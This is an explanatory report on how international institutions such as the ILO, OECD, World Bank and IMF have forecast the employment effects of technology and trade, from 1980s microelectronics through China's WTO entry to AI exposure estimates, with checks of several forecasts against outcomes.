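# How well international institutions have forecast the effects of new technologies on jobs

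## What the institutions publish and how a forecast can be checked

Since the late 1970s, four international institutions have published warnings, forecasts and estimates of how new technologies and changing patterns of trade would affect employment. They first wrote about the microchip and the office computer, then about Chinese imports and industrial robots, and now write a great deal about artificial intelligence (AI). Governments use these figures to plan schooling, retraining and unemployment insurance. The accuracy of the figures is hard to judge, partly because many of the best known were not forecasts.

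The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and trade unions negotiate labour standards. It regularly estimates world unemployment and publishes studies of particular technologies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, compares its members' policies and publishes an annual *Employment Outlook*. The World Bank lends to poorer countries for development. Each edition of its *World Development Report* covers a new theme, sometimes jobs or technology. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors the world economy and lends to governments that run short of foreign currency. It publishes its main forecasts in the *World Economic Outlook*.

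### Reports, staff papers and speeches

These institutions release figures in several ways. A flagship report, such as the *World Economic Outlook*, appears under the institution's name after internal review, but does not bind the member governments. A staff paper carries its authors' names and usually a disclaimer. The head of the institution also gives speeches and interviews, which leave little room for definitions.

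The IMF's much-quoted figure of almost 40% of the world's jobs "exposed" to AI comes from a staff paper, *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024). The paper carries a disclaimer that it "does not necessarily represent IMF views or IMF policy", and it belongs to a series, *Staff Discussion Notes*, that the IMF publishes to draw comment and debate. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, publicised the paper on the day it appeared, and her article *AI Will Transform the Global Economy. Let’s Make Sure It Benefits Humanity* (Georgieva, 2024) credited the figure to staff analysis. *IMF chief warns AI’s ‘slow-moving tsunami’ is coming* (Fore, 2026), a report of her remarks at the annual meetings in Bangkok in October 2026, presented it simply as an IMF estimate.

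*AI and jobs* (2025), by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, reviews the research on AI and employment and carries the usual statement that its conclusions are not necessarily the ILO's. Three of its five authors, Merola, Ernst and Samaan, work at the ILO. The same three also wrote a research brief for the organisation, in which they warned against reading exposure measures as predictions of job displacement. The ILO gave that warning as its own when it announced the brief.

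A disclaimer or flagship status helps show whose claim it is, but doesn't determine whether the claim is sound. It also helps to check spoken claims against the written version, because details can change in the retelling. allAfrica (2026) reported that Georgieva told the Bangkok audience that, in an IMF study of the United States, about 10% of jobs already required advanced AI skills. A January 2026 IMF *Staff Discussion Note* has a narrower finding, that about one in ten job *vacancies* in advanced economies requires at least one new skill of any kind. If the remark was based on that note, vacancies were changed to jobs, and new skills to advanced AI skills, somewhere between the note and the news report.

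### Three kinds of claim

A **dated forecast** names a quantity, a place and a time. The ILO's *Employment and Social Trends 2026* projects a global unemployment rate of about 4.9% for the year, according to Lennon (2026) in *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply*. Its horizon, the period within which a forecast should come true, is twelve months, and anyone can compare it with the data once they arrive. The comparison will reveal almost nothing about AI, however, because interest rates, wars and tariffs also affect unemployment. Even if the rate is exactly 4.9%, AI could have destroyed many jobs while something else created as many.

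A **conditional model scenario** has the form "if this happens, and the economy works as we assume, employment will differ by so much". Checking one requires finding out whether the condition came about, estimating a difference that nobody can observe directly, and knowing what the modellers fixed in advance. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the basic models of automation assume full employment, so a worker who loses tasks to a machine moves smoothly into other work, perhaps at lower pay. Such a model can be used to estimate wages but not to forecast unemployment, which its builders ruled out at the start, so its results are not evidence that jobs are safe.

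A **measure of technical potential** estimates what machines could do, regardless of what employers choose to do with them. In the most famous example, which came from outside the four institutions, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated in 2013 that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They and a group of machine-learning experts judged whether each of 70 occupations could be fully automated, and an algorithm trained on those judgements then gave a probability to each of 702 occupations. "Automation risk" means this kind of probability, the estimated chance that a job *could* technically be automated, and "high risk" usually means above 70%. The OECD's later figure of 14% is the same kind of measure. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) records that the World Bank applied the Oxford probabilities to 40 developing countries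 in its flagship report of 2016.

Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, wrote that their study "wasn't even a prediction" and had no timeline. They have a good case, since they said in the original paper that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs would actually be lost. But they had also written, in a passage that Coelli and Borland quote, that high-probability occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon", and Coelli and Borland take the horizon to be 10 to 20 years. This wording partly explains why readers took the 47% for a forecast. The American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for policymakers, introduced the figure as a prediction of the share of jobs that could be lost.

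### How "exposed" becomes "lost"

Exposure is the share of a job's tasks, or of all jobs, that a technology could perform or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most widely used American scores, which count a task as exposed if a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. By that test, 80% of American workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19% have at least half, so the share of workers reported as exposed depends on the cutoff chosen.

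Suppose an institute studies a country with 100 jobs and finds that in 40 of them, software could do or speed up at least a quarter of the tasks. It reports that 40% of jobs are exposed, and writes in its press release that 40% of jobs "could be affected". One newspaper then reports that 40% of jobs are "at risk", and another runs the headline "AI to wipe out four jobs in ten".

The institute's own data might support a far smaller number. If the exposed tasks make up 30% of the work in those 40 jobs, that is 12 jobs' worth of work. If employers adopt the software for a third of that work, it affects 4 jobs' worth. If the software takes over the task in half of those uses and only helps the person doing it in the rest, it replaces 2 jobs' worth. Even then, two people need not lose their jobs, because cheaper output may bring in more customers. Each of these fractions is a guess about behaviour,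 and none of them comes from the exposure data.

Press reports sometimes misstate these forecasts. The headline of the allAfrica story on Georgieva's remarks gave 60% of *global* jobs, although the story's first sentence gives about 40% and a later paragraph applies the 60% to advanced economies. TechCentral.ie's *IMF says 40% of jobs will be impacted by AI* (2024) divided the affected jobs into those that would disappear and those that would "find replacements in AI", leaving out the jobs that stood to benefit. The institutions' own titles can also mislead. The ILO's *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI* has "risk" in its title, but its text describes one job in four as "potentially exposed" and replacement as not the likely outcome.

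### Four questions

A projection about technology and jobs can be right or wrong about four separate things: what happens to total employment, which occupations do worse than others, when the changes happen, and which people or places are harmed. Total employment can grow even while an occupation shrinks. For example, suppose firms begin to buy accounting software in a country with a million jobs, 50,000 of them held by bookkeeping clerks. Ten years later, total employment has grown 8% and the number of clerks has fallen 10%.

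| | At the start | After ten years | Change | After ten years without the software (assumed) | Effect of the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 1,000,000 | 1,080,000 | +8% | 1,060,000 | +20,000 |
| Clerks | 50,000 | 45,000 | −10% | 52,000 | −7,000 |

An economist who had warned at the outset that total employment would fall was wrong, but one who had warned that clerks would do worse than other workers was right. The 10% understates how far clerks fell behind, because there would be 54,000 of them if they had kept pace with everyone else.

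The fifth column holds the counterfactual, the course that employment would have taken without the technology. Compared with that, the software displaced 7,000 clerks. Displacement means that workers lose jobs, or that employers leave jobs unfilled, because a technology or imports took over the work. The net employment effect is jobs created minus jobs displaced, again compared with the counterfactual, and here it is a gain of 20,000. If only clerks were displaced, the software must therefore have created 27,000 jobs elsewhere, for example in selling it or in firms that grew because their accounts cost less. These results all depend on the assumed counterfactual. If employment would have reached 1,100,000 without the software, the net effect would be a loss of 20,000, even though employment rose by 8%.

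A forecast can also be right about the occupation and the size of the fall but wrong about the timing. If nearly all the fall in clerks' jobs came in the last three years, a government that acted on a forecast of a 10% fall within three years would have built retraining centres too early, and they would have stood half empty for years.

If 2% of clerks retired each year, about 9,500 would leave over the decade. That is nearly twice the 5,000 posts that disappeared, so employers could have made the whole cut without dismissing anyone. The loss would then fall on school-leavers who found no clerk's job to apply for, and a survey of dismissed workers would miss it. If 4,000 of the 5,000 posts were in one town full of insurance offices, the national figures would not show that either.

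The pattern is plausible. According to allAfrica, Georgieva said in Bangkok that an IMF study had found a positive net effect on employment in the areas it examined, but that routine jobs were declining and much of the growth was in lower-paid work. She was most worried about young people looking for a first job. Someone who looked only at the net effect would have missed these problems.

Osborne and Frey recall that in 1960 the economist Herbert Simon predicted the decline of routine jobs, and that case studies by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in the same year found that a little over 80% of the employees affected by a change to computers did routine work such as filing and keeping records. Later research showed that jobs heavy in routine tasks had declined since 1980. Simon and the Bureau were right about which occupations would suffer, but they gave no dates. Osborne and Frey also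 compare their 47% with American farming, which employed over 40% of the workforce in 1900 and now employs less than 2%. A warning in 1900 that four jobs in ten were open to mechanisation would have been right about farm work but badly wrong as a forecast of mass unemployment, because total employment grew several times over while farm work shrank.

### Claims that cannot be scored

A claim with no date can't be proved wrong on timing, because its defenders can always reply that the change is still to come. Georgieva said at Davos in January 2026 that she expected AI to affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies "over the next years", according to Arise News' *Kristalina Georgieva says AI “tsunami” is reshaping the global labour market*. Her claim has no end date, and a job counts as affected if AI has "either enhanced or eliminated or transformed" it, so both a hiring boom and a collapse would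 be consistent with it.

Without a counterfactual, a change in employment cannot be attributed to a new technology. In an article about AI and young workers, Fore reports that 74.4% of Singapore's university graduates found full-time work in 2025, down from 79.4% the year before. The fall is real, but a weak export market or a larger graduating class could also have caused it. Attributing it to AI would require an estimate of how many of these graduates would have found work without AI. Likewise, a rise in employment after a technology arrives does not show that the technology did no harm.

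A measure of technical potential can be partly tested even if it has no date and no counterfactual. Coelli and Borland tested whether occupations with high Oxford scores had done worse than those with low scores between 2013 and 2018. They chose not to test whether 47% of American jobs had vanished, because the scores allowed for no influence on employment except technology. Once they accounted for an older, simpler classification of work as routine or non-routine and manual or mental, the scores added nothing. This is evidence against the scores as a guide to which occupations suffer. Even a better result would not have confirmed the 47% figure, because a list could rank every occupation correctly whether half of all jobs were lost or only one in a hundred.

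## Microelectronics and office computers: ILO and OECD warnings from the late 1970s to 2001

The microprocessor, which puts the central circuits of a computer on a single chip, went on sale in 1971. By 1975 the West German press was calling it the "job killer", according to *The Impact of Technological Change on Employment* (1985), a review that John Evans of the European Trade Union Institute wrote for the Commonwealth Secretariat. In the decade before the review, unemployment in the OECD countries had risen from 3.9% to 8.5% of the labour force. Many people blamed microelectronics because it had spread through factories and offices in the same years.

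### The first studies

In 1980 the ILO published one of the earliest international studies, Juan Rada's *Impact of Microelectronics*. Rada argued that the new chips differed from past inventions because they extended and replaced functions of human intelligence, which made them useful in every sector. He also stressed how quickly inventions were reaching the market, and expected large changes in how work was divided among countries. The French edition, *La micro-électronique et son impact socio-économique* (1982), covered banks, offices and printing as well as industry. In 1983 the ILO published Diane Werneke's *Microelectronics and Office Jobs*, a study of what the chip would mean for women's employment.

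Rada argued that the chip was exceptional because of how widely it could be used. This technical potential was a better guide to where work would change than to how many jobs would be lost.

The OECD held a special session on microelectronics, productivity and employment in Paris in November 1979 and published the proceedings in 1981. It held a second session in October 1981 and published those proceedings the next year as *Micro-electronics, Robotics and Jobs*. Both volumes collect conference papers, so no single figure in them counts as an OECD forecast. By then most industrialised countries had carried out their own studies, which consultants reviewed for the second session. Evans, who cited that review, described most official reports as optimistic about the long run but much more worried about particular industries, occupations and groups in the short run.

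Some national reports were bolder. In 1978 Simon Nora and Alain Minc warned the French president that computers could let banks and insurance companies do without up to 30% of their staff within ten years. According to Evans's figures, employment in French banking and insurance still grew by 2.7% a year between 1974 and 1982, though that was less than half the rate of the previous decade.

The ILO working paper *Employment effects of micro-electronics in the office and service sector* (Hirschhorn and Westin, 1986) studied American offices from 1975 to 1985 and made projections to 2000. It also reviewed employment forecasts for 1960 to 1980 and concluded that forecasters needed a new technique based on social indicators.

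### Job losses in a recession

Evans easily found industries that had adopted electronics and lost jobs. Standard Elektrik Lorenz, a German manufacturer, built a telex machine in which one microprocessor replaced 936 separate parts, which reduced assembly work. The Swedish firm Ericsson cut its production workforce from 15,000 to 10,000 between 1975 and 1978 as it switched from electromechanical to electronic telephone exchanges. Across the European Community, electrical engineering lost 338,000 jobs, or 14.2%, between 1974 and 1982. Printing, publishing and paper lost 255,000, or 12.7%, while computers were replacing hot-metal typesetting.

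These figures are changes in employment, so they overstate displacement to the extent that weak demand and foreign competition would have eliminated the same jobs anyway. They may also understate it because, as Evans pointed out, firms that don't adopt a new technology can lose customers to those that do, and a study of innovating firms will miss the resulting layoffs.

Evans explained why microelectronics can eliminate more jobs in a recession. Suppose new equipment allows 100 workers to produce 25% more. If the firm lowers its prices and sells 25% more, it still needs 100 workers. If its sales rise only 10%, it needs 88. Lower prices also leave customers with more to spend on other things, which creates work elsewhere. In a slump, firms doubt that lower prices will attract many buyers, so they are more inclined to keep prices up and cut staff. They also invest more in labour-saving equipment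 and less in new products. Some of the job losses that people attributed to microelectronics in 1982 were therefore due to the recession.

Differences between countries also count against technology as the main cause of unemployment. The OECD's *Jobs Study* (1994) reported unemployment of about 7% in North America and 10–11% in the European Community, but almost 3% in Japan, although all of them could buy the same chips. The OECD regarded Japan, Germany and Sweden as the leaders in using information technology in advanced manufacturing, and all three had lower unemployment in 1993 than the Community's average of 10.6%.

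Factories were also slow to install the most advanced systems. Fischer (1989), in *The Micro-Electronic Revolution and its Impact on Labour and Employment*, reported fears that displacement would exceed job creation for a long time and raise structural unemployment in the 1980s and 1990s. But he also reported that at the start of 1985 the United States had 48 flexible manufacturing systems (groups of computer-controlled machine tools that need little human help), Japan had 100 and West Germany had 38. These were too few to account for millions of unemployed people.

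### Clerical work

The early warnings about offices need a separate check because they concerned one occupation, and a forecast can be right about an occupation even if total employment grows. The clearest dated forecast came from outside the four institutions, in the National Research Council's *Computer Chips and Paper Clips* (1986). The council, which advises the US government on science, had asked a panel to study technology and women's employment.

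The panel found that American clerical employment had grown by 4.1 million jobs, or 29%, between 1972 and 1982. In its "most plausible worst case" for the period to 1995, clerical employment would grow by only 2.0 million jobs, or 10.5%, while total employment grew by 22.2%. Clerical work's share of all jobs would then fall by at most two percentage points. It reported that keypunch operators and mimeographers were already obsolete, that bookkeeping and stenography had shrunk substantially, and that growth had slowed for bank tellers and data-entry clerks. It expected some workers to lose their jobs and newcomers to have trouble finding a first one, but thought most of these effects would be temporary.

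The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey gives a rough test. Its occupational categories differ somewhat from the panel's and changed again in 2003, so the growth rates below can be compared within each row but only loosely between rows.

| Period | Clerical jobs, United States | All jobs, United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–1982 | +29% | +21% |
| 1983–1995 | about +12% | +24% |
| 2003–2019 | about −9% | +14% |

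The outcome to 1995 was close to the panel's worst case. Clerical employment kept growing, but at about half the pace of total employment, so its share fell by about one and a half percentage points. The number of secretaries, however, fell from about 3.9 million in 1983 to 2.6 million in 2000. Total clerical employment began to fall only after 2000, more than twenty years after the first warnings.

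The people who singled out the office around 1980 were right about where the new technology would affect jobs, but anyone who expected fewer clerks by 1990 was at least a decade too early. The council's panel did better because it estimated how fast clerical work would grow compared with other work, and it gave a year for its estimate.

### The argument about total employment

By the mid-1990s the public debate had moved from office jobs to jobs across the whole economy. About 35 million people were out of work in the OECD countries, compared with an average of under 10 million in the 1950s and 1960s, and many people were talking about "jobless growth".

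The *Jobs Study* denied that technology was an important cause of unemployment. It argued that new technology had always raised incomes, and that spending from those incomes had created more jobs than the machines destroyed. Mass technological unemployment, it argued, could happen only if people had all they wanted or if something permanently held back demand. The OECD conceded that this "may, of course, happen one day". The study's discussion of technology gives no figures or dates for future job gains or losses, so its optimism was an interpretation of history rather than a forecast.

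Some of the OECD's evidence was weak. It pointed out that employment in high-technology manufacturing had expanded since 1970, while low-skill manufacturing lost about 1% of its jobs a year. Countries that moved into high-technology exports had also done better. Manufacturing employment rose 4% in Japan over the 1970s and 1980s and fell 20% in the European Community. But a country can gain factory jobs by taking export markets from its neighbours. Japan's success is evidence that countries benefited from being ahead of others in technology, but it provides little evidence about whether the technology created jobs in the world as a whole.

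A year later the ILO reached the same conclusion about technology as the OECD, but disagreed about the cause of unemployment. *World Employment 1995* estimated that about 30% of the world's labour force was unemployed or underemployed. Labour File's *World Employment Report 1995*, a critical review in an Indian labour journal, quotes the ILO's view that employment problems result from social choices and do not follow inevitably from globalisation, competition or technical change. The OECD blamed job protection, wage floors and benefits for making it harder for economies to adjust. The ILO replied that employment had worsened after 1973 in countries with strict labour laws and in those with loose ones, and pointed to the halving of economic growth after the first oil shock. Labour File's reviewer thought the ILO had put too little blame on both trends and policies, and held that modern technology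 had added considerably to unemployment, but gave no estimate.

In 1996 the ILO tested the idea of jobless growth by comparing 1960–73 with 1974–95. According to SUNS (1996), a Geneva news service on trade and development, the ILO found that jobs grew at a steady pace across both periods, although output grew much more slowly in the second. This is strong evidence against the pessimists. If machines had been replacing workers faster than before, output per worker should have grown faster, but the figures imply that its growth slowed.

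The OECD restated its position in a 1998 report. Physics World's *From technology to jobs* quotes the report as finding that "technology per se is not the culprit" and that the effect on total employment was likely to be positive, as long as the mechanisms that turn technology into jobs were working. Because of that condition, a defender of the forecast could blame any later rise in unemployment on bad policy.

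The institutions were right about the total number of jobs. The number of Americans in work rose from 99 million in 1980 to 137 million in 2000, and by 2007 unemployment across the OECD was below 6%. Computers became far more powerful and more common throughout this period. No one knows how many jobs there would have been without them, but the permanent mass unemployment that people feared in 1980 and again in 1994 did not happen.

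### How computers changed the mix of jobs

Total employment grew, but the share of middle-paid jobs shrank while the shares of high-paid and low-paid jobs rose. Economists call this **job polarisation**, and they described it fully only after 2000.

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, gives the standard explanation. A computer carries out instructions, so it can take over a task once somebody has written down all the rules for doing it. The paper calls such tasks routine, and they include adding up invoices, filing records and guiding a cutting tool along a fixed path. As computers became cheaper, employers had more reason to buy a machine for routine work instead of hiring a person.

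People on middling wages, such as bookkeepers, typists and skilled machine operators, did much of this work. Managers, engineers and doctors also dealt with information, but they used it to make judgements that nobody could reduce to rules. Cheap computing made them more productive, and demand for them rose. Low-paid cleaners, waiters and care assistants did work that required eyesight, movement and dealing with people. Programmers could not reduce these to rules either, so computers did not change most of their tasks. Demand for such services grew as incomes rose, and some people who could no longer find middle-paid work took these jobs.

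Autor, Levy and Murnane tested the idea by combining official descriptions of what American workers did in each occupation with employment data from 1960 to 1998. Industries that adopted computers faster shifted more from routine tasks to problem-solving and communication. They calculated that these shifts could explain 60% of the rise in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

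Maarten Goos, Alan Manning and Anna Salomons found the same pattern across 16 western European countries in *Explaining Job Polarization* (2014). They ranked occupations by pay and tracked each occupation's share of employment.

| Occupations, by pay | Share of jobs, 1993 | Share of jobs, 2010 | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-paid | 31.7% | 37.3% | +5.6 |
| Middle-paid | 46.8% | 37.5% | −9.3 |
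| Lowest-paid | 21.6% | 25.2% | +3.7 |

Office clerks accounted for about two of the nine percentage points that middle-paid jobs lost, and metal and machinery workers for another two. Goos, Manning and Salomons found that employers moving jobs abroad contributed to the decline, but less than the replacement of routine tasks did.

Researchers still disagree about how much computers affected jobs and pay. Employers may give computers to people who would have earned more anyway. Using German data, John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke found in 1997 that workers who used a computer were better paid, but so were workers who used a pencil, by a similar margin. Since pencils were not thought to raise wages, the higher pay of computer users could not simply be credited to computers. Chennells and Van Reenen (1999), in *Has Technology Hurt Less Skilled Workers?*, surveyed more than 70 studies of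 industries, firms and individual workers. They concluded that technology was associated with a more skilled workforce, but that its link with wages weakened once researchers allowed for such differences between workers. They found no consistent effect of new production processes on the number of jobs.

Timing is another difficulty. David Card and John DiNardo observed in 2002 that American wage inequality had risen most in the early 1980s and then levelled off in the 1990s, when computers were spreading fastest. Lawrence Mishel, Heidi Shierholz and John Schmitt argued in *Don't Blame the Robots* (2013) that middle-paid occupations had been losing ground since the 1950s, before computers could have had much effect. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that most American losses of routine jobs came in and around recessions, a pattern not seen in Europe. The concentration of losses around recessions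 fits Evans's account, in which technology makes job cuts possible and a downturn determines when firms make them.

The evidence that computers affected routine work is stronger than the evidence for how much they affected it. Clerks and machine operators lost ground in many countries with different labour laws and trade patterns, which is hard to explain without a common technology. The 60% figure is more doubtful, since it comes from a model and concerns demand for graduates, not jobs lost.

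### What the institutions saw of this change

The OECD predicted total employment much better than its composition. The *Jobs Study* said that technology generally destroys lower-paid, less productive jobs and creates better-paid, more skilled ones. It was right about the growth in better-paid jobs, but technology also displaced bookkeepers and typesetters, who were not at the bottom of the pay scale, and low-paid service work was about to grow.

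The OECD had part of the answer in the same report. It expected many new jobs to be low-paid service jobs, and observed that the United States had already created large numbers of both high-skilled and low-skilled jobs. But it treated the low-paid jobs mainly as a matter of wages and regulation, and did not connect them with the machines that were taking over middle-skilled work.

The OECD's later research looked for a general rise in skills. Colecchia and Papaconstantinou (1996), in *The Evolution of Skills in OECD Countries and the Role of Technology*, found that in most OECD countries in the 1980s employment had grown fastest in high-skilled jobs and had grown slowest or fallen in low-skilled ones. Comparing only the two ends of the skill range, however accurately, can miss a decline in middle-skilled jobs. The OECD therefore advised training unskilled workers and gave less thought to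 experienced clerks whose skills were losing their value.

The OECD judged the timing well. In 1994 its economists wrote that people had seriously underestimated how hard it was to put information technology to use, and noted that factories had taken at least four decades to benefit fully from the electric motor. American productivity growth picked up from about 1995, a quarter of a century after the microprocessor appeared, and total clerical employment fell later still.

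The ILO came closer on the mix of jobs. In its overview of the *World Employment Report 2001*, it explained that computers let firms codify and automate routine tasks, which caused job losses. It also used the term "skill polarization", noting that the networked economy would have unskilled and de-skilled jobs as well as knowledge workers. This was two years before Autor, Levy and Murnane published their study. The ILO explained how jobs would be lost but did not say that the losses would fall on middle-paid work. It did warn that direct access to information could threaten travel agents, whose number in the United States roughly halved over the next 15 years.

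The ILO called itself "guardedly optimistic" about the effect on total world employment, which it described as major but still indeterminate. It gave thin support for this optimism, observing that unemployment had fallen most in a few countries where internet use was widespread, such as Denmark, Finland and Ireland. But by the OECD's figures, unemployment in those countries was unusually high in 1993, at 10.4%, 17.7% and 15.8% respectively, so it could have fallen a long way without the internet.

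The overview's precise numbers were about narrower topics. The ILO expected call centres in the European Union to employ 1.3 million people by 2003, up from an estimated 670,000 in 2001. It also cited an estimate that developing countries could compete for up to 5% of service jobs in industrialised countries, or about 12 million. That estimate had no date and counted jobs that *could* move, just as later automation scores would count jobs that machines could do.

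## China's entry into the World Trade Organization: model forecasts and lost manufacturing jobs

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, the year the ILO's estimate that 12 million service jobs could move to developing countries appeared. Over the next decade, public worry in rich countries centred on factory jobs. World Bank economists had studied China's entry closely and predicted its export growth fairly well. But they could not forecast job losses in the countries that bought those exports, because they had assumed that every worker would stay employed.

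*Economic Impacts of China's Accession to the World Trade Organization* (Ianchovichina and Martin, 2003) projected the effects of entry through 2007. It was a staff working paper, not an official World Bank forecast.

### How the model works

Ianchovichina and Martin used a general equilibrium model, which simulates a whole economy in which prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market. They divided the world into 20 regions and 25 industries. Such models start from accounts for a single year, in this case 1997, that show what each industry in each region bought, sold, exported and paid its workers.

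Modellers next write equations for how people behave. Households spend their income as suits them best, and firms choose the cheapest mix of labour, machinery and materials. Buyers treat a Chinese shirt and a Mexican shirt as similar but not identical, and a number called an elasticity sets how readily they switch when one becomes cheaper. The modellers then change a policy, such as a tariff, and a computer searches for the new prices and wages at which firms sell everything they make. The difference between the old and new solutions is the estimated effect of the policy change.

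A system like this has more unknowns than equations, so the modellers have to fix some of the unknowns in advance, a choice called the model's closure. Ianchovichina and Martin assumed full employment and let skilled and unskilled workers move freely between all non-farm industries. They also held China's trade balance at a fixed share of its GDP, so its imports had to grow roughly as fast as its exports.

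Suppose a country has 1,000 workers, of whom 100 make clothes, and cheap imports eliminate 40 of the clothing jobs. A model that assumes full employment has to keep all 1,000 in work, so it lowers wages slightly until other industries hire the 40. The results show 40 fewer jobs in clothing, 40 more elsewhere, no change in total employment and a gain to everyone who buys clothes. They would be the same even if, in reality, 20 of the 40 never worked again.

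The paper's main table for China lists the change in employment in each of the 25 industries and gives the total as 0.0, with a note that this "reflects the fixed labor supply assumption". Employment in other regions was an input to the model. Ianchovichina and Martin assumed that North America's unskilled workforce would grow by 11% and its skilled workforce by 12% between 1997 and 2007, so Chinese imports could not change those figures.

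They did not treat all workers as perfectly mobile. An earlier version, Ianchovichina, Martin and Fukase (2000), in *Comparative Study of Trade Liberalization Regimes*, had let labour move freely between all industries, farming included. By 2003 the model had a barrier between Chinese farms and the rest of the economy, because rural people needed a permit, the *hukou*, to live in a city and generally could not sell their land. Ianchovichina and Martin represented the permit and similar restrictions as a 34% tax on hiring outside farming. They represented the difficulty of changing occupation with an equation:

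L_N / L_F = α (W_N / W_F)^1.32

Here L is the number of unskilled workers, W is their wage, N stands for non-farm work, F stands for farm work, and α is a constant. If non-farm wages rise by 1% relative to farm wages, the ratio of non-farm to farm workers rises by about 1.3%.

In the model, the changes after 2001 moved 6 million Chinese farm workers into other jobs with the barrier (the 34% tax) in place, and 28 million without it. The modellers therefore knew how much the results depended on whether workers could move. But they included no similar barrier for American workers, so someone who lost a job at a furniture factory in North Carolina could immediately start one at a hospital in Boston.

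### What the World Bank economists projected

Ianchovichina and Martin expected China's share of world exports to rise from 4.4% in 2001 to 7.8% in 2007. They attributed the rise to China's rapid growth, the tariff cuts it had made to prepare for entry, and the changes it still had to make after joining. The 7.8% is therefore close to a forecast for a specific year, although it depends on assumptions about growth.

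Most of their other results estimate the effects of the changes after 2001 alone. The largest effects were on clothing. North America and western Europe had agreed to remove their quotas on Chinese textiles and clothes by 2005. In the model, this and the other changes raised Chinese clothing exports by 106% and employment in the industry by 56%. Chinese employment in drinks and tobacco fell by 33% as high tariffs came down. North America gained $5.3 billion, about half of it from the end of the quotas. Its gain from all the changes since 1995 was $6.1 billion, which rounded to 0.0% of the region's income. India and Vietnam lost because they sold similar goods to the same customers.

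China's share of world goods exports rose from 4.3% in 2001 to 8.7% in 2007, according to WTO figures. The economists had expected a rise of 3.4 percentage points, about three-quarters of the actual 4.4. This is a good result for a six-year projection of such a fast-changing economy. The share kept rising after the forecast period, to 10.4% in 2010 and 13.8% in 2015.

The clothing estimate is harder to check. Chinese clothing exports roughly tripled in value between 2001 and 2007, which is compatible with a policy effect of 106% on top of ordinary growth. But the estimate was conditional on the end of import quotas, and that condition was only partly met. The quotas ended on schedule in January 2005, but within a year the United States and the European Union had both imposed new limits on many kinds of Chinese clothing. The American limits lasted until the end of 2008.

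The model's assumption about the trade balance was wrong. In the model, the changes after 2001 raised China's exports by 16.8% and its imports by 17.3%. But China's current account surplus, a broad measure of the trade balance, grew from a little over 1% of GDP in 2001 to about 10% in 2007. Such a surplus affects which kinds of jobs are created abroad. If China spends its extra export earnings on foreign goods, workers in other countries make those goods, and some of them may have made shirts before. If it lends the money to the United States instead, the shirt factories still close, but the new American jobs are more likely to be in building houses than in making exports.

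### What the US Trade Commission estimated

The US government had ordered its own study from the US International Trade Commission (USITC), an independent federal agency that advises the president and Congress on trade. *Assessment of the Economic Effects on the United States of China’s Accession* (1999) also used a general equilibrium model. It estimated what the American economy of 1998 would have looked like if China had already made the tariff cuts it offered in April 1999.

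They estimated that US imports from China would have been 6.9% ($4.4 billion) higher and US exports to China 10.1% higher. Clothing output would have been 1.2% lower, and footwear and leather 1.9% lower. Any change in American wages would have been below 0.05%. The table of national effects does not include employment.

US imports from China rose from $71 billion in 1998 to $321 billion in 2007, about four and a half times the earlier level. The 6.9% is not directly comparable with this increase, because the staff estimated the effect of one policy, while the increase reflects everything that happened over the period. The staff said they expected a small effect because the United States did not have to change its own tariffs when China joined, so Americans would feel only the indirect effects of Chinese tariff cuts.

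The staff separately studied the end of the clothing quotas. They expected China's share of US clothing imports to rise by about 18 percentage points, to over 30% by 2010, mostly by replacing imports from other countries. The actual share in 2010 was about 40%. The staff also warned that American clothing workers would be among those harmed, probably after the end of 2004, but they lacked the data to estimate how many jobs would be lost. American clothing manufacturers employed about 480,000 people in 2000 and about 160,000 in 2010, although the industry had been shrinking for decades and many of the jobs were lost before the quotas ended.

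The USITC staff were right about which workers would suffer, and roughly right about China's gains in the clothing market. But the summary figures showed a 1% fall in output and no loss of jobs.

### The NAFTA backtest

Timothy Kehoe, an economist at the University of Minnesota, tested this type of model more strictly using the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which the United States, Canada and Mexico brought into force in 1994. He tested three models of its likely effects that academic economists had presented at a USITC conference in 1992. None was an official forecast by an international institution, so their record is evidence about the method, not about the World Bank.

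*Capturing NAFTA's Impact With Applied General Equilibrium Models*, by Kehoe and Kehoe, reviewed four modelling teams' results and reported forecast gains of 2–5% of GDP for Mexico, about 0.1% for the United States and none for Canada. Checking such figures directly is almost impossible, because so much else affects a country's income. Timothy Kehoe's *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models* (2003) instead checked which industries' trade had grown most, and found that the modellers had "drastically underestimated" NAFTA's effect on trade within North America.

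A decade later he repeated the test with more data. Kehoe, Rossbach and Ruhl (2013), in *Using the New Products Margin to Predict the Industry-Level Impact of Trade*, measured how much each industry's trade had grown relative to GDP between 1989 and 2009. They then correlated this with the growth that the modellers had predicted, giving large industries more weight. A correlation of 1 would mean that predicted and actual growth rose and fell together perfectly across industries, and 0 would mean that the predictions were no guide.

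| Model | Trade compared | Industries | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown, Deardorff and Stern | Canadian exports to the United States | 23 | −0.28 |
| Cox and Harris | Canadian exports to the world | 14 | 0.06 |
| Cox and Harris | Canadian imports from the world | 14 | 0.04 |
| Sobarzo | Mexican imports from North America | 21 | −0.12 |
| Sobarzo | Mexican exports to North America | 21 | 0.47 |

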